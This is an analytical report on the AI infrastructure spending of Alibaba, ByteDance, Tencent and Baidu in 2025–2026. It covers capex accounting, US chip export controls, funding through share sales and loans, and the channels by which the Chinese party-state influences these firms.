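# Capital spending of Chinese technology giants on AI and the state's leverage over it

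## Capital spending, private firms and the Chinese party-state

Four Chinese internet companies, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, pay for most of the private AI data centres and AI chips in China. Founders or professional managers run them, and they compete with one another for users, engineers and chips. They also answer to the Chinese party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs. Officials can fine the companies, delay a share listing, warn them against buying a foreign chip or appoint a director to a subsidiary's board. The companies' AI budgets now run to hundreds of billions of yuan. Beijing might leave the sums alone and only rule out certain purchases, or it might nudge the money toward Chinese chips and inland data centres. Or it might try to gather the money into one national programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI),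 AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

### The four companies

Alibaba began in online shopping and still earns most of its revenue there. Its e-commerce arm brought in 206 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026, compared with 48 billion from cloud computing, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Its AI models are called Qwen, and its chip unit, T-Head, designs the Zhenwu series of AI processors, which more than 650 outside customers rent through Alibaba's cloud. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong.

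Tencent, which is listed in Hong Kong, owns WeChat, a messaging and payments app with more than 1.4 billion monthly accounts. It makes its money from games, advertising and financial services. In Tencent's *Results for the Three and Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), management put its Hy models and WorkBuddy, an AI office assistant, at the centre of its plans. Tencent relies on chip suppliers, including Enflame, a Shanghai designer in which it holds a stake.

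ByteDance runs the video app Douyin and created TikTok. Its chatbot and many of its models are called Doubao. It employs its own chip designers. It has never listed its shares, so it publishes no quarterly accounts.

Baidu, the smallest of the four, operates China's best-known search engine and a fleet of driverless taxis. It builds the Ernie models, and its Kunlunxin unit designs AI chips. Its shares trade on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong.

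### What a capital-spending figure contains

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers, chips, buildings and land. Wages and rented computing are running costs and fall outside it. Free cash flow is the cash that a firm's operations bring in, minus its capital spending; when it is negative, the firm must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. The definitions are simple enough, but the same computers can land in quite different lines of the accounts. Suppose a firm wants the use of servers priced at 100 million yuan, and closes its books at the end of September:

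| How the firm gets the servers | Capex booked, July–September | Cash paid, July–September | Where the cash shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys them; delivery in September, payment after 60 days | 100 million | 0 | Capex payments, next quarter |
| Prepays in September for delivery next year | 0 | 100 million | Prepayments, which may sit in operating cash flow |
| Leases them for five years | Usually 0 | 6 million | Lease payments |
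| Rents time on someone else's servers abroad | 0 | 6 million | Running costs |

The firm gets its computing in every case, but its headline capex for the quarter is either 100 million yuan or zero. The first row also shows the difference between accrued capex, which a firm records when it receives the asset, and cash capex, which it records when it pays.

Tencent's accounts for July to September 2026 show how wide these gaps can be. *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (郑, 2026) reports that Tencent booked 81.4 billion yuan of capex (about $12 billion) but paid out only 65.1 billion for it. Operating cash flow was only 2.6 billion because Tencent had deducted large advance payments for computing from it. Tencent also subtracts payments for media content (4.6 billion) and leases (2.0 billion), which brought free cash flow to minus 69.1 billion yuan. Without the prepayments, it would have been plus 16.9 billion.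 From that difference, *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (凤凰网, 2026) calculates that Tencent prepaid about 86 billion yuan for computing in the quarter, more than its entire capex. Together with the cash capex, some 151 billion yuan left the company in three months, nearly twice the capex it booked.

A year earlier, Tencent instead paid more than it booked, 20 billion yuan against 13.0 billion, which management attributed to timing and suppliers' usual 60-day terms, according to Tiger Brokers' *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*. Prepayments can also help the cash flow of a company that receives them. Alibaba had a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, and 陈 (2026), in *阿里最新财报*, noted that larger advance payments from cloud customers had limited the outflow.

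All of these totals include spending on things other than AI. Tencent's capex includes land-use rights, office premises and intellectual property as well as servers and data centres, so its AI capex can only be estimated. The distinction matters less for growth in 2026 than for the level of spending, because computing accounts for most of the increase, as 虎嗅网's *买算力烧穿现金流，腾讯这次真急了* (2026) pointed out. Alibaba's capex rose 75% in the year to the June quarter of 2026, but the company attributed part of the rise to more expensive chip components, so the increase in spending overstates the growth in its computing capacity.

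### Why AI needs the money, and what Washington restricts

Training a model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for users, and its cost rises with every request. WorkBuddy's roughly ten million daily users use more than 100 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. 饶 (2026) reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba lost 10.5 billion yuan on its AI labs and applications in the September quarter, partly because of the cost of answering users of the Qwen app. The chips also need data centres, which need electricity, and China is well placed to supply it. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, describes wind and solar bases, nuclear stations and upgraded coal plants that Chinese planners lay out together with clusters of data centres.

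Chips are the harder constraint. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to supply China with advanced AI chips or the tools to make them, and in November 2026 it extended the requirement to large amounts of remote computing. In a history of Chinese AI policy, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, judge that the early controls had only a modest effect, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. By late 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was telling investors that a chip shortage was holding back training at every Chinese company and might delay Tencent's next model, though he expected domestic chips to cope with inference. The controls also affect where spending appears, because a Chinese firm that rents advanced chips abroad can use a great deal of computing and report very little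 capex. In late 2025 Tencent was running Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips overseas while supply limited its growth at home, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*.

### How the party-state reaches a private company

The most visible channel is regulation. The internet regulator (CAC), the economic planning commission (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) deal most directly with the firms' AI spending. Scholars and companies can influence their rules. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which no developer could do. Scholars objected in public, companies including Baidu lobbied in private, and the final version in July was milder, with the NDRC listed as the second signatory. The Carnegie researchers see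 this as part of a cycle in which the party loosens control when it thinks China is behind and the economy is weak, and tightens it when it feels strong. The success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in early 2025 upset the pattern by restoring the leadership's confidence while growth stayed poor, so the cycle does not clearly predict how officials will treat the AI budgets of 2026.

Officials also give firms informal instructions, known as window guidance, that are usually unpublished and without a stated legal basis. Yu reports that state-linked clouds and data centres have received such guidance to move away from Nvidia products.

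The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members, and all four companies have a party committee. In a state-owned enterprise the committee discusses major decisions before the board does, but a private company's committee has no formal right to do so. It organises members, passes on policy and gives officials a useful standing contact inside the company, but it has no vote on the budget.

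Ownership explains only part of the state's leverage. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) examined the shareholdings of fifteen companies the science ministry had named AI "national champions". State holdings averaged 6.17%, and ten of the fifteen companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, had none. The count covers parent companies or main operating entities, so it can miss golden shares, which are small stakes in subsidiaries that give the state special rights such as a board seat or a veto.

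Cheng and Lim put more weight on personal ties where the state holds no shares. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, has sat in the national legislature, and Baidu's founder, Robin Li, in the top political advisory body. Such seats let the state and the founders influence each other. Li used his to press for rules that would help self-driving cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily.

The state also influences companies through procurement and finance. Government buyers write technical targets into their contracts, and companies develop products to meet them. Local governments offer subsidies, tax relief, land and cheap power. Cheng and Lim's main finding about regulation is that local governments bring AI firms into line with national goals more through these incentives than through commands. Guizhou, a poor inland province, attracted Tencent and Alibaba Cloud to its data-centre park with low-cost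 electricity and land. Local officials compete for projects because their promotion depends partly on measurable growth and visible success with national priorities. They can also be lenient with rules. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis in 2022, when China had no national law on who is liable if one crashes.

The finding about money applies better to small firms than to the four giants. According to Cheng and Lim, Shenzhen, Tencent's home city, offers up to 500 million yuan a year to support AI research and model training. That is about 0.6% of Tencent's capital spending in a single quarter. A grant of that size might influence where a start-up opens its office, but it is unlikely to determine how much Tencent spends. Cheap power and land are worth more to a company building data centres, but they mainly affect where it builds.

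Cheng and Lim worked mostly from company documents, contracts and published policies, which they acknowledge do not capture every channel of influence. An official's phone call, for example, would not appear in a contract, so commands are probably more common than their account implies, especially on a matter as sensitive as foreign chips.

Still, other scholars have reached similar conclusions. Yu calls the system "managed pluralism": governments supply the power, sites, hardware and trained people, then invite companies to compete. Contributors to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand finance site, compare the state to a platform company such as Apple, which sets the terms on which others do business. Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, found that central rules were a mixture of restrictive and supportive, while local rules were supportive. If these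 accounts are right, rivalry between the companies is part of how the system works, and a government that merged their AI budgets would lose competition it has deliberately cultivated.

### Blocking, steering and pooling

People often take evidence of one degree of state control for evidence of another. Blocking means forbidding a use of money, steering means favouring a use, and pooling means placing several firms' resources under one programme.

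The state could block, steer or pool the 100 million yuan of spending on servers in the earlier example. It blocks a purchase if a regulator tells the firm not to buy Nvidia chips, though the firm still decides what to do with the money. It steers the spending if a province halves the electricity bill for servers with Chinese chips. It pools the servers if a ministry assigns them to a cluster where engineers from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance train one model together. Blocking and steering can overlap, since a firm that may not buy foreign chips will probably buy Chinese ones. Pooling requires much more than a ban, which needs little beyond an order and a way to catch offenders. Someone must choose which model to train, settle who owns it, and deal with shareholders whose company's servers are now being used to help a rival. A government's ability to block purchases therefore doesn't show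 that it can run a pooled programme.

A national AGI effort is a programme in which a central authority makes AGI the goal and can direct chips, money and researchers from at least two of the large firms toward it, even when those firms would rather use them for something else. The last condition matters most. It excludes four companies that each pursue AGI on their own account, even with official encouragement, as well as a national plan that mentions AGI or a subsidised data centre that anyone may rent. Better evidence would be a central body with the authority to allocate computing between rivals, or a company that gave up its own flagship model to staff a shared one. Secrecy could hide some of this, but probably not all of it, because a listed company that handed over tens of billions of yuan in servers would have to account for them to shareholders in Hong Kong or New York, although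 ByteDance, which is unlisted, would not.

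## Alibaba's 380 billion yuan plan and its revisions

On 24 February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $56 billion at 2026 exchange rates) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. This was more than it had spent on such infrastructure in the previous ten years, according to 饶. The promise came a week after Xi Jinping met a group of leading entrepreneurs in Beijing. Alibaba's accounts are a better guide than this timing to whether the promise was a political gesture.

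### What Alibaba has spent

Alibaba's fiscal year ends in March, so fiscal 2026 ran from April 2025 to March 2026. In fiscal 2024 capex was just over 30 billion yuan. It then rose quickly:

| Period | Capex (billion yuan) | Free cash flow (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 (April 2024–March 2025) | 86.0 | +73.9 |
| Fiscal 2026 (April 2025–March 2026) | about 123 | −46.6 |
| January–March 2025 | 24.6 | +3.7 |
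| April–June 2025 | 38.7 | −18.8 |
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 | −21.8 |
| October 2025–March 2026 (two quarters) | about 52 | −6.0 |
| April–June 2026 | 67.7 | −44.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | −34.5 |

The two approximate capex figures are estimates based on cash flow. For fiscal 2026 Alibaba reported operating cash flow of 76.2 billion yuan and free cash flow of minus 46.6 billion, and the gap of 122.8 billion is nearly all capital spending. In the June and September quarters of 2025 and the June quarter of 2026, the same gap was within about 2% of reported capex. Subtracting spending in the first two quarters leaves about 52 billion for October 2025 through March 2026.

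Alibaba's capital spending varies widely from quarter to quarter. It averaged about 26 billion yuan a quarter over that winter, jumped to 67.7 billion in the June quarter of 2026, then fell 25% to 50.5 billion in the September quarter, which was still 60% more than a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the June jump to higher component prices, the timing of its purchases and buying more CPUs, the general-purpose processors on which AI agents run ordinary software. Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) lists much the same reasons for September, along with a faster build-out of computing capacity. No single quarter is a good guide to the plan, but spending in the June and September quarters totaled 118 billion yuan, almost as much as Alibaba spent in all of fiscal 2026.

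If the three years run from April 2025, Alibaba had spent about 241 billion yuan, or 63% of the pledge, by the halfway point at the end of September 2026. At the September 2026 rate, it would pass 380 billion around the middle of 2027, about nine months early. A small part of the capex is unrelated to AI. According to Alibaba, finance chief Toby Xu put AI and cloud capex at about 120 billion yuan for the four quarters to September 2025, when total capex was about 127 billion.

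Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) reports Wu as saying in August that Alibaba had already spent half of the 380 billion yuan "this year", under a plan for 2026–29. Half would be 190 billion, and Alibaba spent far less than that in the first half of 2026. But its capital spending from April 2025 to June 2026 comes to about 190 billion, so Wu's "half" seems right and the dates look like a reporting error.

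### How the plan grew

In September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that the company would add to the 380 billion yuan. Two months later he said only that capital spending might exceed the plan, depending on supply and demand, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. Spending then slowed for two quarters. Chip supply is a plausible reason, though Alibaba's purchases vary so much from quarter to quarter that timing alone might explain the slowdown.

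Wu did not announce a new three-year total in either statement. At the September 2026 conference he instead set a longer-term goal, saying Alibaba's data centres worldwide would exceed 20 gigawatts by 2032, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. This goal describes the size of the data centres and their power supply, but their cost depends heavily on which chips they use, so it can't be converted precisely into yuan. It was still clearly much bigger than the 2025 pledge, but Wu put it in doubt two months later.

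### Where the money comes from

Alibaba's free cash flow went from an inflow of 73.9 billion yuan in fiscal 2025 to an outflow of 46.6 billion in fiscal 2026, a swing of about 120 billion. AI spending explains only part of this. Operating cash flow fell by 87 billion yuan, nearly three-quarters of the swing, while the capital spending deducted from it rose by 33 billion. Alibaba cited its investment in both cloud infrastructure and quick commerce (delivery of meals and groceries within about an hour), where it faced expensive competition.

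Operating cash flow had begun to recover by the June quarter of 2026, when it rose 11%, and Alibaba attributed the larger outflow to cloud infrastructure alone. Cash and other liquid investments fell from 521 billion to 475 billion yuan that quarter, even after 11 billion of net new bank borrowing. At that rate of outflow, the remaining funds would last more than two and a half years, although some of them are matched by debt.

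Alibaba nevertheless agreed on 23 August 2026 to sell 710 million new shares to investors outside the United States at HK$112.70 each, for HK$80.0 billion before costs (Alibaba 2026). All of the net proceeds are to go into AI. *Alibaba seeks HK$80 billion placement* (Cheng 2026) called it the company's first new share sale since its Hong Kong listing in 2019. Alibaba had already sold convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares, in September 2025, and announced then that the proceeds would focus on cloud infrastructure and international commerce.

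Alibaba priced the share sale 8.4% below the previous close, and its Hong Kong shares fell 8.5%, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba's $12 Billion Share Sale to Fund AI Push Sends Stock Lower* (2026). (The headline figure converts Hong Kong dollars as if they were yuan; the sale was worth about $10.2 billion.) The net proceeds of HK$79.7 billion were some 69 billion yuan, roughly the capex of one June quarter. Alibaba had almost stopped buying back its own shares, spending $162 million on them in the June quarter, less than 2% of what it spent on capex.

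The e-commerce group made an adjusted operating profit of about 39 billion yuan in each of the two quarters from April to September 2026, several times what the cloud business earned.

### The commercial case

Management's argument begins with demand. Cloud revenue reached 61.0 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, up 53% from a year earlier. Revenue from outside customers grew 64%, so the growth does not depend on Alibaba's own AI labs renting servers from its cloud. Sales of AI-related products rose to 17.9 billion yuan from 12.4 billion a quarter earlier. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%* puts the cloud unit's margin at 14.5%, up from 12% in the June quarter.

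In August Wu told analysts that spending on AI computing would pay for itself within three years at current margins. He said the industry consensus was that the shortage of AI computing would not ease much before 2030, according to Guancha's *阿里CEO：AI算力投入预计在三年内回本* (2026). If margins keep rising, he said, payback could shorten to two and a half years or even two, according to Jiemian's *阿里吴泳铭：AI算力Capex投资回报确定性非常高，Capex投入三年内回本* (2026). For 100 million yuan of servers to pay for themselves in three years, customers must pay about 33 million yuan a year more than the servers cost to run, or 50 million a year for a two-year payback.

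That return is hard to find in the accounts so far. Recovering 241 billion yuan in three years would take about 80 billion a year after running costs, but AI-related products were bringing in only about 72 billion a year before any costs. The comparison is unfair to Wu in some ways, because many of the servers had only just arrived and some earn ordinary cloud revenue that Alibaba does not label as AI. But others serve Alibaba's own AI labs and the Qwen app, and the division that runs both lost 24.4 billion yuan over the June and September quarters, while the cloud division made 14.5 billion. Wu's claim could therefore hold for servers rented to paying customers but not for the programme as a whole.

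Wu has a steeper longer-term target of more than $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, at a 20% margin. According to Wallstreetcn's *把 677 亿押进算力、回购按下暂停键，阿里赌一场三年回本*, annualized revenue from AI products was 49.5 billion yuan in the June quarter, or 35% of cloud revenue from outside customers. That implies a total of about 141 billion yuan ($21 billion) a year, which Alibaba would have to increase almost fivefold to reach the target.

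### T-Head

Wu told analysts in August that margins would rise substantially as Alibaba's own T-Head chips replaced bought ones in its data centres, Reuters reported. A cloud company that buys processors pays the seller's profit as well as the cost of manufacture. T-Head designs CPUs, storage chips and networking chips as well as AI processors, so Alibaba can tailor the parts of a server to one another.

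In August the company began renting out linked groups of its Zhenwu M890 processors, which together can run models of more than two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A month later it unveiled the V900, due on sale in the first quarter of 2027. Wu called it the most powerful AI chip in China, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026), but his company is selling the chip and has not yet released it. The 650 outside customers already renting Zhenwu processors are better evidence that the designs work, although customers that cannot get Nvidia chips may settle for less capable ones.

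In November 2026 Alibaba moved to list T-Head as a separate company. Caixin put T-Head's annual revenue at about ten billion yuan. A listing would let T-Head raise its own money, which it will need if it has to supply most of Alibaba's new computing.

### The November 2026 warning

Alibaba needed more from T-Head after Washington extended its licensing rules to remote computing that month. On 19 November Wu told analysts that computing policy had changed a great deal in every region. He said that, on an initial assessment, Alibaba might lower the 20-gigawatt target and reduce its capital spending somewhat, while investing more actively in Chinese chips and their suppliers, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He gave no new figure for the target or for capital spending.

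Wu also expected cloud revenue to grow by only 30% to 45% in 2027. Caixin reported that Alibaba's new AI computing after that year would come mainly from T-Head, and Wu thought growth would return to 50% or more as Chinese production expanded in 2028. He kept the $100 billion revenue target for 2030, which is still mathematically possible, but only if 50% growth returns and lasts for years.

Spending may keep rising despite the warning. 饶 reported Wu as saying that investment would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, with cash flow turning positive in the second half of 2028. Alibaba could spend more over those eighteen months and still build less by 2032 than it had intended. It will probably still meet its 2025 pledge, since spending the remaining 139 billion yuan by March 2028 would take only about 23 billion a quarter, less than half of what it spent in the September quarter.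 The expansion beyond that pledge looks doubtful, especially abroad. The timetable also depends on T-Head getting enough chips made, which Wu cannot guarantee.

### Customers, cash and policy

Much of the surge in Alibaba's spending began before the entrepreneurs met Xi. Capex in October–December 2024 was already 31.8 billion yuan, some 80% more than in the previous quarter, and a company has to order servers well ahead of delivery. The meeting can hardly have caused that increase, but it may have influenced the announcement. Alibaba had paid an 18.2 billion yuan antitrust fine in 2021 and had good reason to show Beijing a large domestic investment, particularly one it was likely to make anyway.

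Alibaba's later decisions mostly look like responses to customer demand and its own cash position. It cut back on buybacks and sold shares to outside investors who were free to refuse them. In November, Xu was still promising to invest prudently, according to market conditions, and to restore positive free cash flow as early as possible. Executives on an earnings call have a strong incentive to give shareholders a commercial explanation, and they would probably have said much the same if officials had pressed for a bigger number. But cloud revenue from outside customers has grown enough to explain a good part of the spending without any pressure from Beijing.

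American policy clearly changed the plan in November 2026. The result suits Beijing quite well, since more of Alibaba's money will now go to Chinese chips and less to foreign ones, but that does not mean Beijing made the decision.

Alibaba's use of T-Head chips is the hardest case to interpret. Higher margins, Washington's restrictions and Beijing's wish for a domestic supply are all reasons to use them, so it is impossible to tell from the purchases alone which reason was decisive. It would be more informative if Alibaba turned down Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to license and Alibaba's customers wanted to rent.

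## ByteDance's budget, known mainly from press reports

ByteDance probably spends more on AI infrastructure than Alibaba, but it doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders can't check this. Nearly every figure for its budget comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Some of them may have had reasons to favour a large number, which can help a company borrow or recruit. A figure that appears in twenty outlets may also have a single source, since most coverage repeats a few reports by Bloomberg, Reuters, the Financial Times, the South China Morning Post and The Information.

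### From 80 billion yuan to talk of $100 billion

Published estimates begin with 2024, the year after ByteDance launched Doubao. Only the first two rows below describe money spent.

| Year | Amount | Status | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80 billion yuan ($11 billion) | Broker's estimate of spending | 2024 |
| 2025 | $21.5–25 billion (about 150–170 billion yuan) | Estimates of spending | December 2025 and May 2026 |
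| 2026 | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | Preliminary plan | December 2025 |
| 2026 | More than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | Raised plan | 9 May 2026 |
| 2026 | Up to $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan) | Under discussion | 27 May 2026 |
| 2027 | $100 billion (about 670 billion yuan) | Discussed, with conditions | 19 August 2026 |

The Chinese broker Zheshang Securities estimated that ByteDance's capital spending in 2024 almost matched that of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. Zheshang expected ByteDance's spending to double to 160 billion yuan in 2025, which seems to have been about right. Crypto News Navigator, a news aggregator, put that year's spending at $21.5 billion, while Aesop Academy (2026), a digest that drew on Bloomberg's reporting, put it at roughly $25 billion.

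ByteDance's first budget for 2026 was a cautious 160 billion yuan, about 7% above the lower estimate for 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025). By May the plan had passed 200 billion yuan, according to two people who spoke to Feng for *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). One of them attributed the increase to higher memory chip prices and the company's growing commitment to AI. As at Alibaba, part of the increase therefore covers higher prices rather than additional computing power.

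Eighteen days later the reported figure more than doubled. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) described internal discussions, so both reports could be true. The 200 billion yuan may have been the working plan and $70 billion the most that executives were considering. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) still treated the two figures that way in September. In November, according to 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026), people familiar with the matter described an investment of up to $70 billion as central to ByteDance's AI strategy but gave no year for it. Actual spending in 2026 probably falls short of $70 billion, because if ByteDance had budgeted $30 billion in early May, it would have had less than eight months to obtain another $40 billion worth of chips and buildings during a chip shortage.

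The figure for 2027 is even less firm. According to 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), ByteDance had discussed it only on the condition that the economy and the business climate stayed favourable. Washington's restrictions on remote computing came three months later.

The research firm Rhodium Group expects thirteen listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). That total excludes ByteDance, which would add about a fifth to it under the May plan and half at the $70 billion ceiling.

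### A fifth of China's data-centre capacity

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, has tried to measure ByteDance by the data-centre capacity it leases instead of its budget. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than a thousand sites and puts China's data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, a fifth of it leased by the largest tenant. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) identifies that tenant as ByteDance. Its share is nearly five gigawatts, more than Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or Huawei uses.

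The estimate of a fifth is uncertain because published figures for China's total capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, as Everlyn and colleagues acknowledge. A fifth of the country's data-centre capacity is also not the same as a fifth of its AI computing. Much of the capacity has little to do with training models, since ByteDance has to store and recommend videos for Douyin. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* puts AI and other high-performance facilities at 39% of China's installed capacity.

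Leasing also complicates the budget, because ByteDance's capex may include only the servers it puts in a landlord's building. One likely example is a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to the data-centre operator VNET. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images and other data to estimate that the campus draws 221 megawatts for computing, cost $8.4 billion and uses Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI considers it possible but not certain that ByteDance owns and uses those chips. At the site's cost of about $38 million a megawatt, $70 billion would pay for about 1.8 gigawatts, or more if landlords paid for the buildings.

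Chinese media reported in September that ByteDance was negotiating with operators for another five or six gigawatts in Ulanqab, which would more than double its present capacity in China. The city lies in one of the inland computing hubs that Beijing has promoted since 2022. The choice fits state policy, but cheap land and power would attract a large tenant anyway.

### Nvidia, Chinese suppliers and ByteDance's own chips

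About half of ByteDance's first 2026 budget, 85 billion yuan (roughly $12 billion), was for AI processors. The company also hoped to buy 20,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips at about $20,000 each if Washington and Beijing allowed it, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*. That order would have cost $400 million, around 3% of the processor budget, so it looks more like a trial than a plan to rebuild around Nvidia. As of May 2026, Washington had approved H200 exports, but Beijing had not yet let Chinese companies import them.

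Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50% to 75% of their capex on foreign chips, according to Goldman Sachs, and that share is now falling. Feng reported that ByteDance had given domestic chips a larger part of its 2026 budget, partly to reduce its geopolitical risk and partly in response to official pressure. Press reports seldom give the size of ByteDance's orders, so it is unclear how the company divides them between Huawei and Cambricon, the best-known Chinese designers. In *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (Liu, 2026), analysts expected some of the money to go to second-tier designers and considered Iluvatar CoreX of Shanghai the best placed. Reuters reported in June that ByteDance was in talks to buy Iluvatar chips for inference and was considering a similar arrangement with Baidu, a direct competitor in chatbots. ByteDance has also negotiated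 for millions of chips from Qualcomm, an American company, to run AI agents.

ByteDance's own chip programme concentrates on inference, where a company that knows exactly which models it will run can design a processor around them. It uses both Arm designs, which require a licence from a British company, and RISC-V, an open standard that anyone may use. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company is preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year by 2030 on substrates, the layered boards that connect a processor to the rest of a server. This is more than ByteDance first budgeted for all its AI processors in 2026, and a substrate is normally a small part of a processor's cost, so either the planned chip programme is enormous or the figure covers more than substrates. The money will also not help much if suppliers cannot make enough substrates,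 and Huawei and other Chinese chip companies are competing for the same capacity.

### Computing abroad

Overseas data centres serve TikTok's users and have given ByteDance access to Nvidia chips that it could not bring into China. TikTok's American computing runs in Oracle's data centres in Texas. ServerNews puts the capacity that Chinese cloud companies rent abroad at about four gigawatts and lists ByteDance sites or projects in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil, Australia, Norway and Finland. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* gives the price of the Thai project as $25 billion. That equals the higher estimate of everything ByteDance spent in 2025, though the project presumably covers several years.

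Reports give very different prices for ByteDance's campus in the northeastern Brazilian state of Ceará. 凤凰网, relaying Bloomberg, described a 300-megawatt site under construction for $10 billion. Data Centre Magazine gave $39 billion for a campus that would start at 200 megawatts and grow to nearly a gigawatt. These prices work out at about $33 million and $39 million a megawatt, so the reports probably describe different stages of the same project. In November ByteDance was looking for developers for a second, larger phase at the port of Pecém, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026). To receive the tax breaks there, ByteDance must export the data it processes instead of serving Brazilian customers.

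Malaysia has attracted both American and Chinese companies, and *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes the building boom there as a test of how far Washington's chip restrictions reach. ByteDance is the anchor tenant of a Bridge Data Centres campus in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. It is also one of the Chinese companies leasing a total of about $3 billion of AI computing from the British company Nscale, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI in *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

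The US licensing rule of November 2026 puts those arrangements at risk, and ByteDance could lose more from it than a company that built mainly in China. ByteDance can still own or lease a data centre in Johor, but the building is worth much less without the chips.

### Profits and a dollar loan

ByteDance pays for most of this spending from its own business. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* cited three people with knowledge of the results as saying that profit fell by a single-digit percentage in the first half of 2026, to $20 billion, even though revenue rose about 30%, to $120 billion. Net profit was therefore about 17% of revenue, down from 22% to 24% a year earlier.

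ByteDance's profit for 2025 is less certain. Bloomberg's sources put it at roughly $50 billion. The Chinese business newspaper Yicai had reported a fall of more than 70%, which would leave a little over $9 billion, according to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, disputed that account and said that profit had grown, excluding changes in the cost of preferred shares and staff options. The 2026 results imply that ByteDance earned more than $20 billion in the first half of 2025 alone, which supports Li's account of the underlying business. The lower figure probably includes large non-cash accounting charges.

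In the summer of 2026 ByteDance also sought a bank loan. It asked for $20 billion, received offers of more than $30 billion and settled on $29.6 billion, nearly three times its previous overseas loan of $10.8 billion in 2024. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the lending. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) reported that the loan runs for three years, with an option to extend to five, at an initial interest rate 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. The rate on the previous loan was 0.85 points above SOFR. ByteDance pledged no assets or shares as security. The banks had not signed by early September, when Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026) described the company as still finalising the deal.

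If the second half of 2026 matched the first, profit and the loan together would come to almost exactly $70 billion. ByteDance would have somewhat more cash than that, because depreciation lowers profit without using cash, and because it agreed in March to sell its games studio Moonton for more than $6 billion. It could therefore afford to spend at the ceiling for one year. Spending $100 billion in 2027 would require much higher profits or another very large loan.

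### Room to manoeuvre between two governments

TikTok's advertising and shopping businesses greatly increased first-half revenue, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). China restricts capital leaving the country, but ByteDance can use foreign earnings or borrowed dollars to pay for a data centre in Brazil without asking officials for permission to convert yuan. One source told Reuters that the new loan was for projects outside China.

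Chinese banks took more than 60% of the loan, according to Outlook Business, which relayed Reuters, so it is less foreign than the choice of coordinators suggests. Their share comes to about $18 billion. The state controls China's largest banks, and officials who disliked ByteDance's overseas plans could discourage the Chinese lenders from renewing the loan when it falls due. ByteDance might find other lenders, since many wanted to take part, but it would probably have to pay more.

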